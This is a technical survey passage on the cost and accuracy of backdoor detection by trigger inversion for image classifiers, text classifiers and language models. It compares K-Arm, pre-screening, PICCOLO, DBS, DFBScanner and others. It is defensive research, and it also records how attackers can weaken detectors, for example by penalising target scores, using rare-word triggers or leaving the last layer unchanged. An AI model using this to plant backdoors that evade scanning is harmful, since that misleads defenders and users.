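Wang and colleagues tried this on YouTube Face, where the full scan takes 5.2 hours. After each step, they listed the 100 labels, out of 1,283, with the smallest masks. After the first ten steps, about 80 of the 100 labels stayed on the list from one step to the next. To be cautious, they ended the first phase only when the overlap between consecutive lists had stayed above 50 labels for ten steps.

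The first phase took 35 minutes. The full search then ran for the top 100 labels and another 100 chosen at random, which took 44 minutes. The whole scan took 1.3 hours, 75% less time than the full scan. It flagged the correct label with an anomaly index of 3.92, compared with 3.91 in the full scan, and wrongly flagged 9 other labels instead of 23.

The random labels are included for the outlier test. If the defender finished only the 100 labels with the smallest masks, the median mask size would be unusually low and the target label would stand out less.

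The first phase still visits every label, so the scan time keeps growing linearly. It took about 1.6 seconds per label, compared with 14.6 for a full search. If the number of full searches stays at 200, then on the same card

scan time ≈ 1.6 seconds × N + 44 minutes

A model with 10,000 labels would take a little over five hours instead of 41. The saving cannot exceed about 89%, however many labels there are. The first phase alone would take about a month for the 1.6 million pairs of source and target classes in YouTube Face.

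### When the shortlist misses the target

Shen and colleagues call this approach pre-selection and describe a TrojAI model on which it fails. The model has 14 labels and a universal backdoor. After ten steps, pre-selection kept the five labels with the smallest triggers. The target label's trigger was still larger than most of the others, so pre-selection discarded that label, and no later step in the scan could restore it.

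They also sampled 100 backdoored models from each of the first four TrojAI rounds. After a short initial optimization, the target class had the smallest trigger in only 60% to 70% of the models. Further optimization raised the share to about 90%, but the number of steps needed differed between rounds, so no single cut-off suits them all. Pre-selection judged 58% of TrojAI models correctly on average, compared with 50% for random guessing. Wang and colleagues' early stopping succeeded on three backdoored models, which is too few to show how often a shortlist misses the target class.

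### K-Arm: letting a discarded label return

Shen and colleagues' K-Arm divides the optimization into short rounds, chooses which arm to continue before each round, and never permanently discards an arm. It schedules universal and label-specific arms together, for a total of N² arms in a model with N classes, or 529 arms for 23 classes.

1. In the warm-up, K-Arm optimizes every arm for two rounds. A round ends when the search finds a smaller trigger than before that still works on more than 99% of the clean samples. If ten passes through the samples produce no such trigger, the round fails.
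2. K-Arm draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is above 0.3, it picks the arm with the highest score. Otherwise it picks any arm at random.
3. It optimizes that arm for one more round and updates the arm's score.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it finds a sufficiently small trigger or the time budget runs out.
5. It declares a backdoor if the smallest trigger is below a fixed size, which is 300 for TrojAI models and 350 for ImageNet models.

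The score rewards arms whose triggers are shrinking quickly or are already small:

score = (first trigger size − current trigger size) / time spent on the arm + 100,000 / current trigger size

The paper prints the first difference with its terms reversed, which would favour arms whose triggers do not shrink, but its explanation makes the intended order clear.

Suppose that after 20 seconds each, one arm's trigger has shrunk from 5,000 pixels to 3,000 and another's from 1,500 to 1,400. The first arm scores 100 + 33 = 133 and the second 5 + 71 = 76. K-Arm continues with the first, although pre-selection would select the second because its trigger is smaller. If the first trigger later shrinks to 250 pixels, the size term alone contributes 400, and K-Arm stays with that arm.

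A clean label may produce a fairly small trigger early on, but the trigger then usually stops shrinking and the label's score falls, so a target that started slowly can overtake it. Random picks help less when there are many arms. With 529 arms, a given arm has a 0.3/529 chance, or about 1 in 1,760, of being picked at random in any round. An arm that scores poorly after the warm-up is therefore picked mainly when the other arms' triggers stop shrinking. In about 10% of the sampled models, the target's trigger never became the smallest.

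According to Reese and colleagues, K-Arm cuts scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with Neural Cleanse and ABS, a method that selects suspicious neurons. But the warm-up still covers every arm. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that it takes up most of the computation when there are many arms, so they reduce the number of arms before it starts.

### Pre-screening without optimization

Pre-screening uses the scores a classifier gives all labels before it picks the highest. When an attacker stamps the trigger on images of many classes and relabels them as the target class, the images still show their original contents, so the model also learns to associate those contents with the target label. That label therefore tends to score fairly high even on clean images of other classes.

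For universal backdoors, Shen and colleagues keep a label only if it ranks in the top 25% of labels on at least 65% of the clean samples. For label-specific backdoors, they keep a source-target pair only if the target ranks in the top 25% on at least 90% of the source class's samples. On ImageNet, this pre-screening reduced the universal arms from 1,000 to 20.

The test needs one forward pass per clean image, because each pass gives the scores of all labels. With 20 images for each of 1,000 classes, it takes 20,000 forward passes and covers all 999,000 pairs and all 1,000 labels. A single trigger search with 32 images per step and 1,000 steps would take as much compute as 64,000 forward passes. Pre-screening the whole model can therefore take less compute than searching for a trigger for one label.

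The number of arms that pre-screening removes depends on the model, but the thresholds guarantee a minimum. Only 250 of 1,000 labels can be in the top quarter for any one image. To pass, a label must be there for at least 65% of the images, so at most 250/0.65, or 384, labels can pass. The same reasoning limits the pairs to about 28% of the original number. A compute budget based on the ImageNet result of 2% could be too low by a factor of 19 for universal arms.

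Pre-screening relies on an assumption that an attacker can weaken. When Shen and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models with a penalty on the target class's score for clean images, K-Arm's detection accuracy fell from 100% to 40%, but the models' own accuracy also fell, from 80% to 65.5%.

Pre-screening can also detect a backdoor without any trigger search. Shen and colleagues tested it on an attack that generates a different trigger for each input, so the trigger recovered for the target class is not unusually small. With slightly stricter thresholds, pre-screening alone identified all the backdoored CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign models in their test, with no false alarms.

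### The symmetry check

Shen and colleagues observed that natural features usually work in both directions. If a dog's nose makes the model classify cats as dogs, a small feature of cats will probably make it classify dogs as cats. A backdoor usually works in only one direction, because the attacker trained the model only to send the source class to the target.

K-Arm's symmetric version searches in both directions whenever it selects a pair of classes. It divides the pair's score by the score of the reversed pair, so a pair ranks highly only if its trigger is much easier to find in that direction than in the reverse. In one clean TrojAI model, a natural feature turned class 4 into class 20, and Neural Cleanse and ABS both mistook it for a trigger. A similarly small pattern turned class 20 into class 4, which shows that the two classes simply look alike.

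The extra search roughly doubles the time spent on each selected pair. Universal arms do not use it, because natural features rarely work on images of every class.

Ex-Ray, another method from TrojAI, checks a trigger after a scanner has found it. It uses clean samples to identify the features that normally distinguish the two classes, and treats the trigger as natural if it changes only those features. This adds computation for each trigger found rather than for each arm.

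### Time and accuracy together

Shen and colleagues timed all the methods on the same graphics card. TrojAI's second round includes universal and label-specific backdoors in models with up to about 23 classes. The ImageNet figures come from 14 models for universal backdoors and 13 for label-specific ones, and about half of each group are clean.

| Method | TrojAI round 2 | ImageNet, universal | ImageNet, label-specific |
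|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | over 30,000 s, did not finish | 221,000 s, 71% correct | over 1,000,000 s, did not finish |
| Pre-selection | 3,708 s, 51% | 43,000 s, 64% | 171,000 s, 54% |
| ABS | 1,527 s, 62% | 4,900 s, 100% | 389,000 s, 100% |
| K-Arm | 1,956 s, 76% | 19,000 s, 88% | 86,000 s, 85% |
| K-Arm with pre-screening | 141 s, 75% | 224 s, 100% | 2,000 s, 85% |
| K-Arm with pre-screening and symmetry | 341 s, 89% | not used | 4,000 s, 100% |

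For universal backdoors on ImageNet, K-Arm with pre-screening was almost 1,000 times faster than Neural Cleanse. K-Arm's scheduling accounts for a factor of about 12 and pre-screening for a factor of 85. In TrojAI's first round, where models have only five classes, K-Arm took 276 seconds, compared with 624 for Neural Cleanse. The speedup is therefore likely to be much smaller for classifiers with few classes.

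The 86,000-second scan for label-specific ImageNet backdoors with plain K-Arm presumably covered only some of the 999,000 pairs. Covering them all would leave less than 0.09 seconds for each, far too little for two rounds of warm-up. The time is therefore a poor basis for a budget. The accuracy figures are also uncertain because there were so few ImageNet models, and the gap between 71% and 100% for universal backdoors is a difference of only four models.

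### Why searching everything was less accurate

K-Arm was also more accurate than Neural Cleanse's full search where both finished. In TrojAI's first round, K-Arm judged 90% of models correctly and Neural Cleanse 72%. Shen and colleagues attribute much of the difference to Neural Cleanse fully optimizing clean labels and then mistaking the natural features it finds for triggers. K-Arm stops optimizing most clean labels early, while their triggers are still large.

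Each additional arm adds another chance of such a mistake. Suppose a full search on a clean pair has a 0.2% chance of producing a misleadingly small trigger, and the searches are independent. With 506 pairs, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁶, or about 64%. With 50 pairs, it is about 10%. Pre-screening therefore reduces the risk of false alarms as well as the compute.

Two other exhaustive methods, TABOR and DLTND, each took more than 26,000 seconds per model in the second round and were right only 55% and 60% of the time, respectively.

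### Does K-Arm work on other models?

TrojAI tested K-Arm on models its developers had not seen. In each of the first four rounds, K-Arm ranked first or second, took 201 to 290 seconds per model and reached an AUROC of 0.90 or 0.91. Neural Cleanse exceeded the time limit in all four.

Hussein, Janakiraman and AbdAlmageed (2023), in *Trojan Model Detection Using Activation Optimization*, got much worse results from K-Arm's published code than those reported on TrojAI. On test sets of 200 models each, K-Arm's AUROC was 0.48 for CIFAR-10, 0.56 for Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) and 0.50 for transformer-based ImageNet models, all close to guessing. Hussein and colleagues were promoting a rival detector and may not have tuned K-Arm's settings as carefully as its developers did. But TrojAI's test models resembled the training models given to participants, so K-Arm's good results there may not carry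 over to other models. Before relying on K-Arm's short scan times, a defender should plant backdoors in a few models of the kind to be scanned and check that K-Arm finds them.

### Selecting neurons instead of labels

ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation) looks for suspicious neurons instead of trying each label. It runs clean images through the model, raises the output of individual neurons and checks whether the images all switch to the same label. It then takes the most suspicious neurons, ten in Shen and colleagues' tests, and searches for a trigger that activates them.

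The number of trigger searches in ABS depends on how many neurons the defender selects, so it does not grow with the number of labels. The stimulation step, however, takes longer in models with more neurons. Like other pre-selection methods, ABS can also miss the backdoor, because it searches only the neurons on its shortlist. In one TrojAI model, the neuron responsible for the backdoor ranked 134th.

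ABS correctly classified every ImageNet model in Shen and colleagues' tests, but its accuracy averaged only 69% on TrojAI. Scanning for label-specific backdoors on ImageNet took it 389,000 seconds, or four and a half days, even though it doesn't search every pair of classes.

### One search for all labels

Harikumar, Le and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Backdoor Detection in Neural Networks*, avoid choosing a target at all. A universal trigger sends every image to the same label, so their method, Scalable Trojan Scanner (STS), looks for a pattern that makes the model's outputs for different images as similar as possible. It minimizes

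Σ ‖f(x′ⱼ) − f(x′ₖ)‖ + λ · |m|

over all pairs of clean images j and k. Here x′ is an image with the candidate trigger, f(x′) is the model's list of label probabilities and |m| is again the size of the mask. The formula contains no target label, so one search replaces N.

STS then applies the recovered trigger to the images and computes the entropy of the predicted labels:

entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

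where pᵢ is the share of images that the model assigns to label i. If all the images go to one label, the entropy is zero. If a backdoor works on at least 99% of images, the entropy for 43 traffic signs cannot exceed 0.135, which Harikumar and colleagues use as the threshold. Their backdoored traffic-sign models scored at most 0.011 and their clean ones at least 4.85. The threshold does not depend on the triggers for other labels, so there is no need for Neural Cleanse's outlier test.

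STS scanned ten traffic-sign models in about two hours, while Neural Cleanse took more than nine. STS runs one search per model instead of 43, but the saving was much smaller than 43-fold because each STS search took about as long as ten Neural Cleanse searches. STS took about 12 minutes per model, and Neural Cleanse took at least 75 seconds per label. At those rates, STS would save almost nothing on a model with ten labels. On a model with 1,000 labels, it could be about 100 times faster if its search took no longer than it does with 43.

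Harikumar and colleagues tested STS on 50 clean and 50 backdoored models for each of two datasets, and it classified all of them correctly. But the networks had only four layers, and each backdoor had a single target. A label-specific trigger would also defeat the method, because it changes too few predictions on a mixture of classes to make the outputs agree, while on images from the source class alone the outputs already agree without any trigger.

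*BAN* (2024) also avoids looping over labels. It slightly changes the model's weights to increase its errors on clean images. A backdoored model assigns many of the misclassified images to the target label, while a clean model spreads them more evenly across labels. A mask over the model's internal features strengthens this effect. On CIFAR-10, *BAN* classified 97% of models correctly, compared with 61% for Neural Cleanse.

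It took 56 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 1,133 seconds on a 200-class subset of ImageNet. The running time grew about 20 times, as did the number of labels, even though the method does not search each label separately. The ImageNet images are also larger, and the defender's clean set, which is 1% of the training data, grows from 500 images to 2,600. BTI-DBF, which also does not loop over labels, took 77 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 5,793 on the ImageNet subset. So when a paper claims that a method's running time does not depend on the number of labels, the defender still has to allow for larger images, larger networks and more clean samples.

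*Isolate Trigger* checks individual inputs without looping over the labels. Its first step takes 0.27 seconds for a traffic-sign image, and only suspicious images go on to a second step, which takes 22 seconds.

### Making each search cheaper

In *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, Tao, Shen and colleagues keep the separate searches but make each one faster. Neural Cleanse multiplies the mask by the colour pattern, so a change in either alters the best value of the other, and the search can get stuck on a trigger that is larger than necessary. Tao and colleagues drop the mask and give each pixel two adjustable values, one to brighten it and one to darken it. The method tends to keep both values at zero unless changing the pixel helps.

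On eight pairs of ImageNet classes, Tao and colleagues' search took an average of 4.3 minutes, compared with 9.2 for Neural Cleanse. Its triggers changed between about 430 and 820 pixels instead of roughly 26,000, and they worked on 62% of new images instead of 42%. When Tao and colleagues added their search to K-Arm, K-Arm's accuracy on 300 TrojAI models rose by 2%.

A faster search reduces the time spent on each arm but not the number of arms. For all 999,000 pairs of ImageNet classes, it would cut the total from about 18 years to 8. It can be combined with pre-screening, and the two savings multiply. The 2.15-fold speedup may be too optimistic for a real scan, because Tao and colleagues measured it on clean models, for which they recommend a faster, simplified version of the search. They found that backdoored models need the full version.

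### Image scanners in 2026

Recent scanners still differ on whether to search every class. *CLIP-Inspector* runs a separate search for each candidate label but limits it to 32 steps on 1,000 images. It was right on 47 of 50 models, but in these tests it searched only 50 candidate labels, and the researchers made sure the real target was among them. A defender who picked 50 of the 1,000 ImageNet labels at random would include the target only 5% of the time. Without a reliable shortlist, the scan has to cover all 1,000 labels and takes 20 times as long.

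*Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) skips the search for triggers. Its scanner, DFBScanner, reads only the weights of the model's last layer, which turn the internal features into a score for each label. Training a model to assign triggered images to a target label often leaves unusual values in that label's part of the layer. In some models the label's average weight is too high, while in others only its bias, a constant added to the score, is unusual. DFBScanner therefore combines several measures and compares the result with what is normal for clean models.

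It needs no images and takes about one millisecond per model on an ordinary processor, almost regardless of the number of classes. In tests on more than 5,000 backdoored models with 20 kinds of trigger, it detected 97.17% of the backdoors and wrongly flagged 0.95% of clean models. Yu and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse takes more than eight days on a model with 250 classes, and that BARBIE, a recent method that also needs no images, takes more than five hours on a model with 200.

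DFBScanner identifies a suspected target but recovers no trigger, so the defender cannot confirm the result by applying the trigger to clean images. It also depends on the backdoor leaving traces in the last layer, and an attacker who left that layer unchanged might avoid detection. Trigger inversion could serve as a second check on the models it flags. DFBScanner would scan 1,000 clean models in one second and wrongly flag about ten. If K-Arm with pre-screening took 224 seconds per model, as it did on ImageNet, checking those ten would take about 37 minutes. The second check would still miss the 2.83% of backdoored models that DFBScanner had passed as clean.

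## Text classifiers: few labels, a large input vocabulary

A text classifier usually has far fewer labels than an image classifier, so a scan needs fewer searches. But each search is harder because text consists of separate words, which an optimizer cannot adjust by small amounts. The sentiment models that Liu and colleagues scanned with PICCOLO have two labels, positive and negative. The entity-recognition models they scanned, which mark names as people, places and so on, distinguish four or six types of entity. *CLIBE* (2024), a later scanner for text models, gives two to four as the usual number of classes.

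A sentiment model with two labels has two arms, one for each target label. Universal and label-specific arms are the same here, because each target label has only one possible source label. A model with four entity types has 12 source-target pairs, and one with six has 30, compared with 999,000 for ImageNet. The number of arms depends on the labels, so BERT's input vocabulary of 30,000 tokens doesn't increase it.

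Neural Cleanse's outlier test can never flag a model with only two labels, so text scanners compare their results with a fixed threshold instead. For DBS, the second scanner in this section, Shen and colleagues set the threshold using a quarter of the TrojAI training models, knowing which ones were backdoored.

Trigger position also adds searches. Some TrojAI triggers work only in the first half of a text and others only in the second, so PICCOLO runs its optimization twice, once with the trigger at the beginning of each text and once at the end. The number of searches to budget for is the number of arms times the number of positions.

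### Why gradients stop at the token lookup

A text model splits its input into numbered tokens. In BERT, "way" is token 2126, so the model looks up row 2126 of its embedding table and passes the 768 numbers in that row to the first layer. Unlike every later step, this lookup has no gradient. There is no row 2126.3, so the search cannot shift a token number slightly and see whether the loss falls. *T-Miner* (Azizi, Tahmid et al., 2021) gives this as the reason Neural Cleanse cannot be applied directly to text.

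The search could skip the lookup and adjust the 768 numbers directly, but the result rarely matches a real token. Liu and colleagues tried this on the model whose trigger is the word "immensity". They found a vector that made the model assign the target label to all 20 clean sentences, but the closest word, "lankan", had an attack success rate of only 25%.

### A weighted mixture of tokens

GBDA (Gradient-based Distributional Attack) replaces the lookup with an average over the whole vocabulary. It comes from Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*. Each position in the text holds a weight πⱼ for every token j. The weights are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and the model receives

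e(π) = Σⱼ πⱼ e(j)

where e(j) is the embedding of token j. If one token has all the weight, the sum is that token's ordinary embedding. Otherwise it is a blend, and the search can change the blend gradually.

The chain rule then gives the gradient for every weight. If g is the gradient of the loss for the blended embedding,

∂ℓ/∂πⱼ = g · e(j)

One backward pass through the model produces the gradient g. One dot product per token then shows whether giving that token more weight would reduce the loss.

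GBDA computes the weights by adding random noise to a list of numbers, dividing the results by a temperature, and applying a softmax, which turns them into positive weights that add up to 1. At a low temperature, nearly all the weight goes to one token. For a text of n tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, the search adjusts n × V numbers. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) also uses the mixture but computes it without the noise, because it needs only derivatives and no sample texts.

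Guo and colleagues designed GBDA to make a model misclassify individual texts. It reduced the accuracy of three transformer models to below 10% on almost every task they tried, without needing a backdoor. A scanner therefore has to find one insertion that works on many texts. Liu and colleagues adapted GBDA by inserting the same adjustable positions into every clean sentence. The defender has to choose the number of positions in advance because, as *SPARTA* (2025) points out, GBDA does not readily extend to adding or deleting tokens.

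The search often ends with the weight spread over several tokens. The scanner then tests the tokens with the most weight as ordinary text. This worked poorly for the trigger "immensity", which BERT-style models split into "im", "men" and "sity". With three adjustable positions, GBDA gave high weights to "im", "van" and "duty" in every position. No combination of the top ten candidates from each position had an attack success rate above 70%, compared with 100% for the real trigger. GBDA adjusts each position independently, so it doesn't favour tokens that form a word together.

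### PICCOLO: searching for whole words

PICCOLO assigns the weights to words instead of tokens. Its dictionary has 7,000 common words, and each unknown trigger word is a list x of 7,000 weights. A fixed matrix translates words into tokens, and the embedding table translates tokens into embeddings:

e = x × M(word to token) × M(token to embedding)

Because "immensity" has a single weight in x, its three tokens gain or lose weight together. In TrojAI's fifth round, 357 backdoored models had triggers containing words that split into several tokens. GBDA missed 197 of these models, and PICCOLO detected 160 of those 197.

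A search for one target works as follows:

1. PICCOLO inserts two unknown words into the clean sentences.
2. It computes each weight as (tanh(z) + 1)/2, which always lies between 0 and 1, and adjusts z by gradient descent for 100 epochs, or passes through the sentences.
3. Every 30 epochs, it rescales the weights of each word so that they add up to 1.
4. It takes the highest-weighted candidates for each of the two words: ten each for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and 20 each for GPT-2.
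5. It tests the candidates singly and in pairs. If any has an attack success rate above 90%, it declares a backdoor.

GBDA normalizes the weights at every step. Liu and colleagues found that this stops real trigger words from gaining much weight, so PICCOLO waits 30 epochs to rescale them. When they replaced the tanh function and the delayed rescaling with an ordinary softmax method, accuracy on the sixth-round test models fell from 90.7% to 77.6%. Searching for tokens instead of words reduced accuracy from 90.7% to 81.9%.

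Padding can increase the compute per step. The longest word in the dictionary has seven tokens, so the matrix gives every word seven positions and fills the unused ones with padding. The paper also pads the words of the clean sentence this way, which turns a 25-word sentence into 175 tokens. A compute budget based on 30 tokens would then be too low by a factor of nearly six. Software could avoid most of the extra compute by padding only the trigger words.

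The loss can also penalize triggers that work on a clean model for the same task. This helps exclude words such as "terrible", which would make any sentiment model predict a negative review. But it means running a second model forward and backward at each step, which roughly doubles the compute if the two models are the same size.

### Detecting a backdoor from part of its trigger

PICCOLO may recover only one or two words of a long trigger, and those words may have little effect on their own. One TrojAI model has the trigger "discern knew regardlessly commentator ceaseless judgements belief". No single word or pair of words from it works reliably. The three words "discern belief commentator" work together, but "commentator" ranked only 330th among the recovered words. Testing every set of three words from the top 330 would require about 5.9 million combinations, or 119 million forward passes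 at 20 sentences per combination.

Liu and colleagues avoid this with a test they call word discriminativity analysis. A model trained on a backdoor has learned to notice the trigger's words and to use their presence in choosing a label. The test looks for this in the summary vector, the list of numbers from which the classifier makes its final decision:

1. For a candidate word, PICCOLO collects the summary vectors of sentences with and without the word. It trains a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier's weights θ show where the model records the word's presence.
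2. It then varies each number in randomly drawn summary vectors and measures how much the score for the suspected target changes. The average changes form an importance vector I.
3. It computes the dot product θ · I. A value above 170 counts as evidence of a backdoor.

In the model with the seven-word trigger, the word "belief" scored 193, while the highest score in a clean comparison model was 119. Without this test, PICCOLO's accuracy on the sixth-round test models would have dropped from 90.7% to 76.9%, mainly because it would have missed more backdoors. But the threshold of 170 is empirical, and a classifier built differently could need another value.

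The test also takes compute. In an experiment that established the idea, Liu and colleagues inserted each word into 2,000 sentences. Doing the same for 20 candidate words would take 42,000 forward passes, including 2,000 for the sentences without an inserted word. By comparison, one optimization run of 100 epochs with 20 sentences takes as much compute as 4,000 forward passes. PICCOLO skips the test when a word or pair has already exceeded 90%, so clean models are probably slower to scan because they seldom produce such a word.

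### DBS: lowering the temperature

DBS (Dynamic Bound-scaling) keeps the weights on tokens and makes the search settle on real ones. It uses ten trigger positions, each with a weight for all 30,522 tokens in BERT's vocabulary. The weights come from a softmax with temperature λ:

weight of token j = exp(wⱼ/λ) / Σₖ exp(wₖ/λ)

Suppose one token has w = 5 and all the others have w = 0. At λ = 2, that token gets 0.04% of the weight. At λ = 0.5 it gets 42%, and at λ = 0.25 it gets 99.99%. Lowering the temperature λ therefore turns a blend of thousands of tokens into something very close to a single token.

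Neither extreme works well throughout a search. At a high temperature, the optimizer easily finds blends that force the target, even in clean models, because training never covered such inputs. At a low temperature, small changes in w can replace one token with another, and the optimizer gets stuck on real tokens that fail to produce the target. The true trigger has a low loss at every temperature, so Shen and colleagues start high and reduce λ gradually:

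1. DBS optimizes the weights for a fixed number of epochs.
2. If the loss is below a set bound, DBS halves λ and continues from the same point.
3. If the loss is above the bound, DBS multiplies λ by 5, up to a maximum of 2, and adds random noise to every w.
4. Whenever the weights correspond to real tokens and the loss is low, DBS saves the result as its best trigger.
5. It stops after 200 epochs and compares the lowest loss with the detection threshold.

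The third step is called backtracking. A single failure more than reverses two halvings of λ. If λ has fallen to 0.125, for example, a failure raises it to 0.625, which gives the search another chance to find a different group of tokens.

Shen and colleagues tested both ideas on 20 backdoored and 20 clean models for each of three tasks. With a constant temperature, accuracy was 60% to 63%, because DBS flagged many clean models. Without backtracking, accuracy was 85% to 90%, and DBS missed 20% to 30% of the backdoors. The full method's accuracy was 93% to 98%.

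### Running times and accuracy

T-Miner trains a second network to rewrite texts from a source class so that the suspect model assigns them to a target class. It does this instead of optimizing the trigger. It then checks whether the words this network adds change the classification of most texts and produce unusual activity inside the suspect model. It needs no clean samples, because it trains the network on random word sequences, but it has to train a new network for each suspect model.

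The table gives average scanning times and detection accuracies from Liu and colleagues. They do not say which TrojAI round the sentiment timings come from, so the table pairs those timings with accuracies from the fifth-round test set, which includes all three architectures. The entity-recognition accuracies are from the seventh round.

| Models | PICCOLO | GBDA | T-Miner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, DistilBERT | 279 s, 89% | 281 s, 69% | 2,829 s, 57% |
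| Sentiment, BERT | 350 s, 87% | 480 s, 76% | 3,272 s, 58% |
| Sentiment, GPT-2 | 513 s, 86% | 415 s, 76% | 3,341 s, 56% |
| Entities, DistilBERT | 405 s, 92% | not tested | not tested |
| Entities, BERT | 343 s, 90% | not tested | not tested |
| Entities, MobileBERT | 458 s, 93% | not tested | not tested |
| Entities, RoBERTa | 537 s, 85% | not tested | not tested |
| T-Miner's own models (GRU) | 34 s, 94% | 32 s, 93% | 1,790 s, 88% |

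GRU models are small recurrent networks that predate transformers. PICCOLO scanned them about ten times faster than the transformers, while T-Miner took more than half as long as it had on the transformers. T-Miner therefore probably spends most of its time training its own network, which it must do regardless of the size of the model it scans.

Azizi and colleagues report 98.75% accuracy for T-Miner on 1,100 models they trained themselves. Its results on the TrojAI models were near random. Those models are larger, and many have more complicated triggers. On the "immensity" model, T-Miner added a different word to each text, and none of the examples that Liu and colleagues list had an attack success rate above 30%.

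PICCOLO's accuracy also depends on the trigger. In the fifth round, it detected 96% of backdoors with single-character triggers, 83% with word triggers and 68% with phrases or sentences. It missed most of the models whose trigger was one particular sentence of more than 30 words. It did better on syntactic triggers, which ONION fails to catch, with an accuracy of at least 90% across six combinations of dataset and model. In one poisoned training set, the phrase "when you" appeared 120 times, compared with 3 times in the clean set, so the model had effectively learned a phrase that PICCOLO could recover.

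Shen and colleagues report that DBS took about 200 seconds per sentiment model, with 95% accuracy on the sixth-round test set. T-Miner took 3,076 seconds on the same set, with 52% accuracy. DBS took 599 seconds per entity-recognition model, with 92% accuracy, and 532 seconds per question-answering model, with 91%. These times include all the trigger positions and types that DBS tried, on one Quadro RTX 6000 card with 24 GB of memory.

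Liu and colleagues do not name their GPU, so readers cannot tell from the two papers which scanner is faster. *CLIBE* timed both on an RTX 3090 and found that its own method took about as long as PICCOLO and moderately longer than DBS. The accuracy figures for both scanners come largely from one research group, but TrojAI provides some outside confirmation for PICCOLO. PICCOLO ranked first in the sixth and seventh rounds, with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.94 on models that the organizers scanned on their own servers.

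### Why more labels added so little time

An entity-recognition model has 6 to 15 times as many pairs as a sentiment model, yet PICCOLO took about the same time on BERT for both tasks, and DBS took only three times as long for entity recognition. According to *CLIBE*, both scanners use a selector based on K-Arm to avoid searching every pair in full.

Shen and colleagues run DBS for 20 epochs on each pair of entity types and continue with the two most promising pairs. If those two then receive the full 200 epochs, four entity types require

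12 × 20 + 2 × 200 = 640 epochs

compared with 2,400 for a full search of all 12 pairs. Six types require 1,000 epochs instead of 6,000. As with early stopping on images, this risks discarding the real pair too soon.

The saving reduces the compute needed for each pair, but the number of pairs still grows quadratically with the number of labels. A topic classifier with 14 labels has 182 pairs and would need 4,040 epochs, more than six times as many as a model with four entity types. About 90% of those epochs would go to the initial comparison. The short times in the table therefore apply to classifiers with few labels, not to one that sorts customer messages into a hundred categories.

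The running times are also much longer than estimates based on operation counts. In the earlier example of a classifier with 100 million parameters, one step on 20 short sentences took 2.4 × 10¹¹ operations. Two targets, two positions and 100 epochs make 400 steps, or 9.6 × 10¹³ operations. A processor sustaining 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish these in about one second, but PICCOLO took 350 seconds on BERT. Padding every word to seven tokens might account for a factor of six or seven. Longer texts, the tests on candidate words and a mostly idle processor probably explain much of the rest.

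### What the input vocabulary costs

PICCOLO can only recover words that are in its dictionary. To test how much this limits detection, Liu and colleagues built dictionaries of 14,000 and 21,000 words and trained backdoored models with triggers from outside the smaller ones. The table shows what share of the 80 backdoored models in each group PICCOLO detected.

| PICCOLO's dictionary | Triggers from words 7,001 to 14,000 | Triggers from words 14,001 to 21,000 |
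|---|---|---|
| 7,000 words | 58% | 53% |
| 14,000 words | 83% | 52% |
| 21,000 words | 85% | 87% |

PICCOLO detects more than 80% of the backdoors when its dictionary includes the trigger words, but misses nearly half when the dictionary lacks them. Attackers have good reason to use rare words, which ordinary users are unlikely to type by accident, and a list of common words omits them. Perplexity filters, however, catch rare words best.

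Liu and colleagues could not go beyond 21,000 words because their graphics card ran out of memory. The likely cause is the word-to-token matrix. For each word it holds seven lists of 30,522 numbers, one number for each BERT token. If the software stores every entry in four bytes, 7,000 words need

7,000 × 7 × 30,522 × 4 bytes ≈ 6.0 GB

and 21,000 words need about 18 GB. At 28,000 words the matrix alone would take 24 GB, the entire memory of the card that Shen and colleagues used, before counting the model and its intermediate results.

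Storing the matrix differently would remove this limit. Each list of 30,522 numbers is all zeros except for a single 1, so the software could store just the token's number. It could also multiply the matrix by the embedding table once, before the search begins. The result holds seven embeddings of 768 numbers per word and gives the same trigger embeddings and gradients. It takes about one fortieth of the original memory, which is 0.15 GB for 7,000 words, 0.45 GB for 21,000 and 2.2 GB for 100,000.

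The stored form also affects compute. Multiplying one trigger word by the full 7,000-word matrix and computing the gradient takes about 6 × 10⁹ operations, so two trigger words would add 5% to the step of 2.4 × 10¹¹ operations in the earlier example. With the combined table, they would add about 0.1%.

Detection rates stayed high with the larger dictionaries. Liu and colleagues do not mention needing more epochs for them, but they also give no running times for these searches. A defender who enlarges the dictionary should time a few searches and check for additional false alarms, which the experiment did not measure because it included only backdoored models.

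DBS searches over the tokens that the model already uses, so it needs no dictionary of words. Its ten positions hold 305,220 adjustable numbers, or about 1.2 MB, and can represent any word in the model's vocabulary as a sequence of tokens. But DBS has no constraint that keeps the tokens of a word together, so it relies on its changing temperature to find combinations such as "im", "men" and "sity".

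## Language models: when any token or text can be the target

For trigger inversion, a language model resembles a classifier with tens of thousands of labels, one for each token in its output vocabulary. If an attacker wants every triggered reply to begin with "Click", that token is the target, or the first token of a longer target. A defender who does not know the target could run one search per token, as Neural Cleanse runs one per label.

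In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues give vocabularies of 32,000 tokens for LLaMA2-7B and 256,000 for Gemma-7B. The table below uses 128,000, from the earlier example of an 8-billion-parameter model. It also includes BERT's 30,522 tokens for comparison, although a BERT classifier outputs labels rather than tokens. PICCOLO took 279 seconds to scan a sentiment model with two labels, or about 140 seconds per label. The other times are illustrative and multiply that figure by the number of arms.

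| Possible targets | Universal arms | Time on the same small model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 labels | 2 | 279 s (measured) |
| 1,000 classes | 1,000 | 1.6 days |
| 30,522 tokens | 30,522 | 49 days |
| 128,000 tokens | 128,000 | 207 days |
| Two-token texts from 128,000 tokens | 16.4 billion | 72,000 years |

The number of possible targets grows exponentially with their length. Shen and colleagues' seven-token example, "Micheal! He is the best", is one of 32,000⁷ possible texts, or about 3 × 10³¹.

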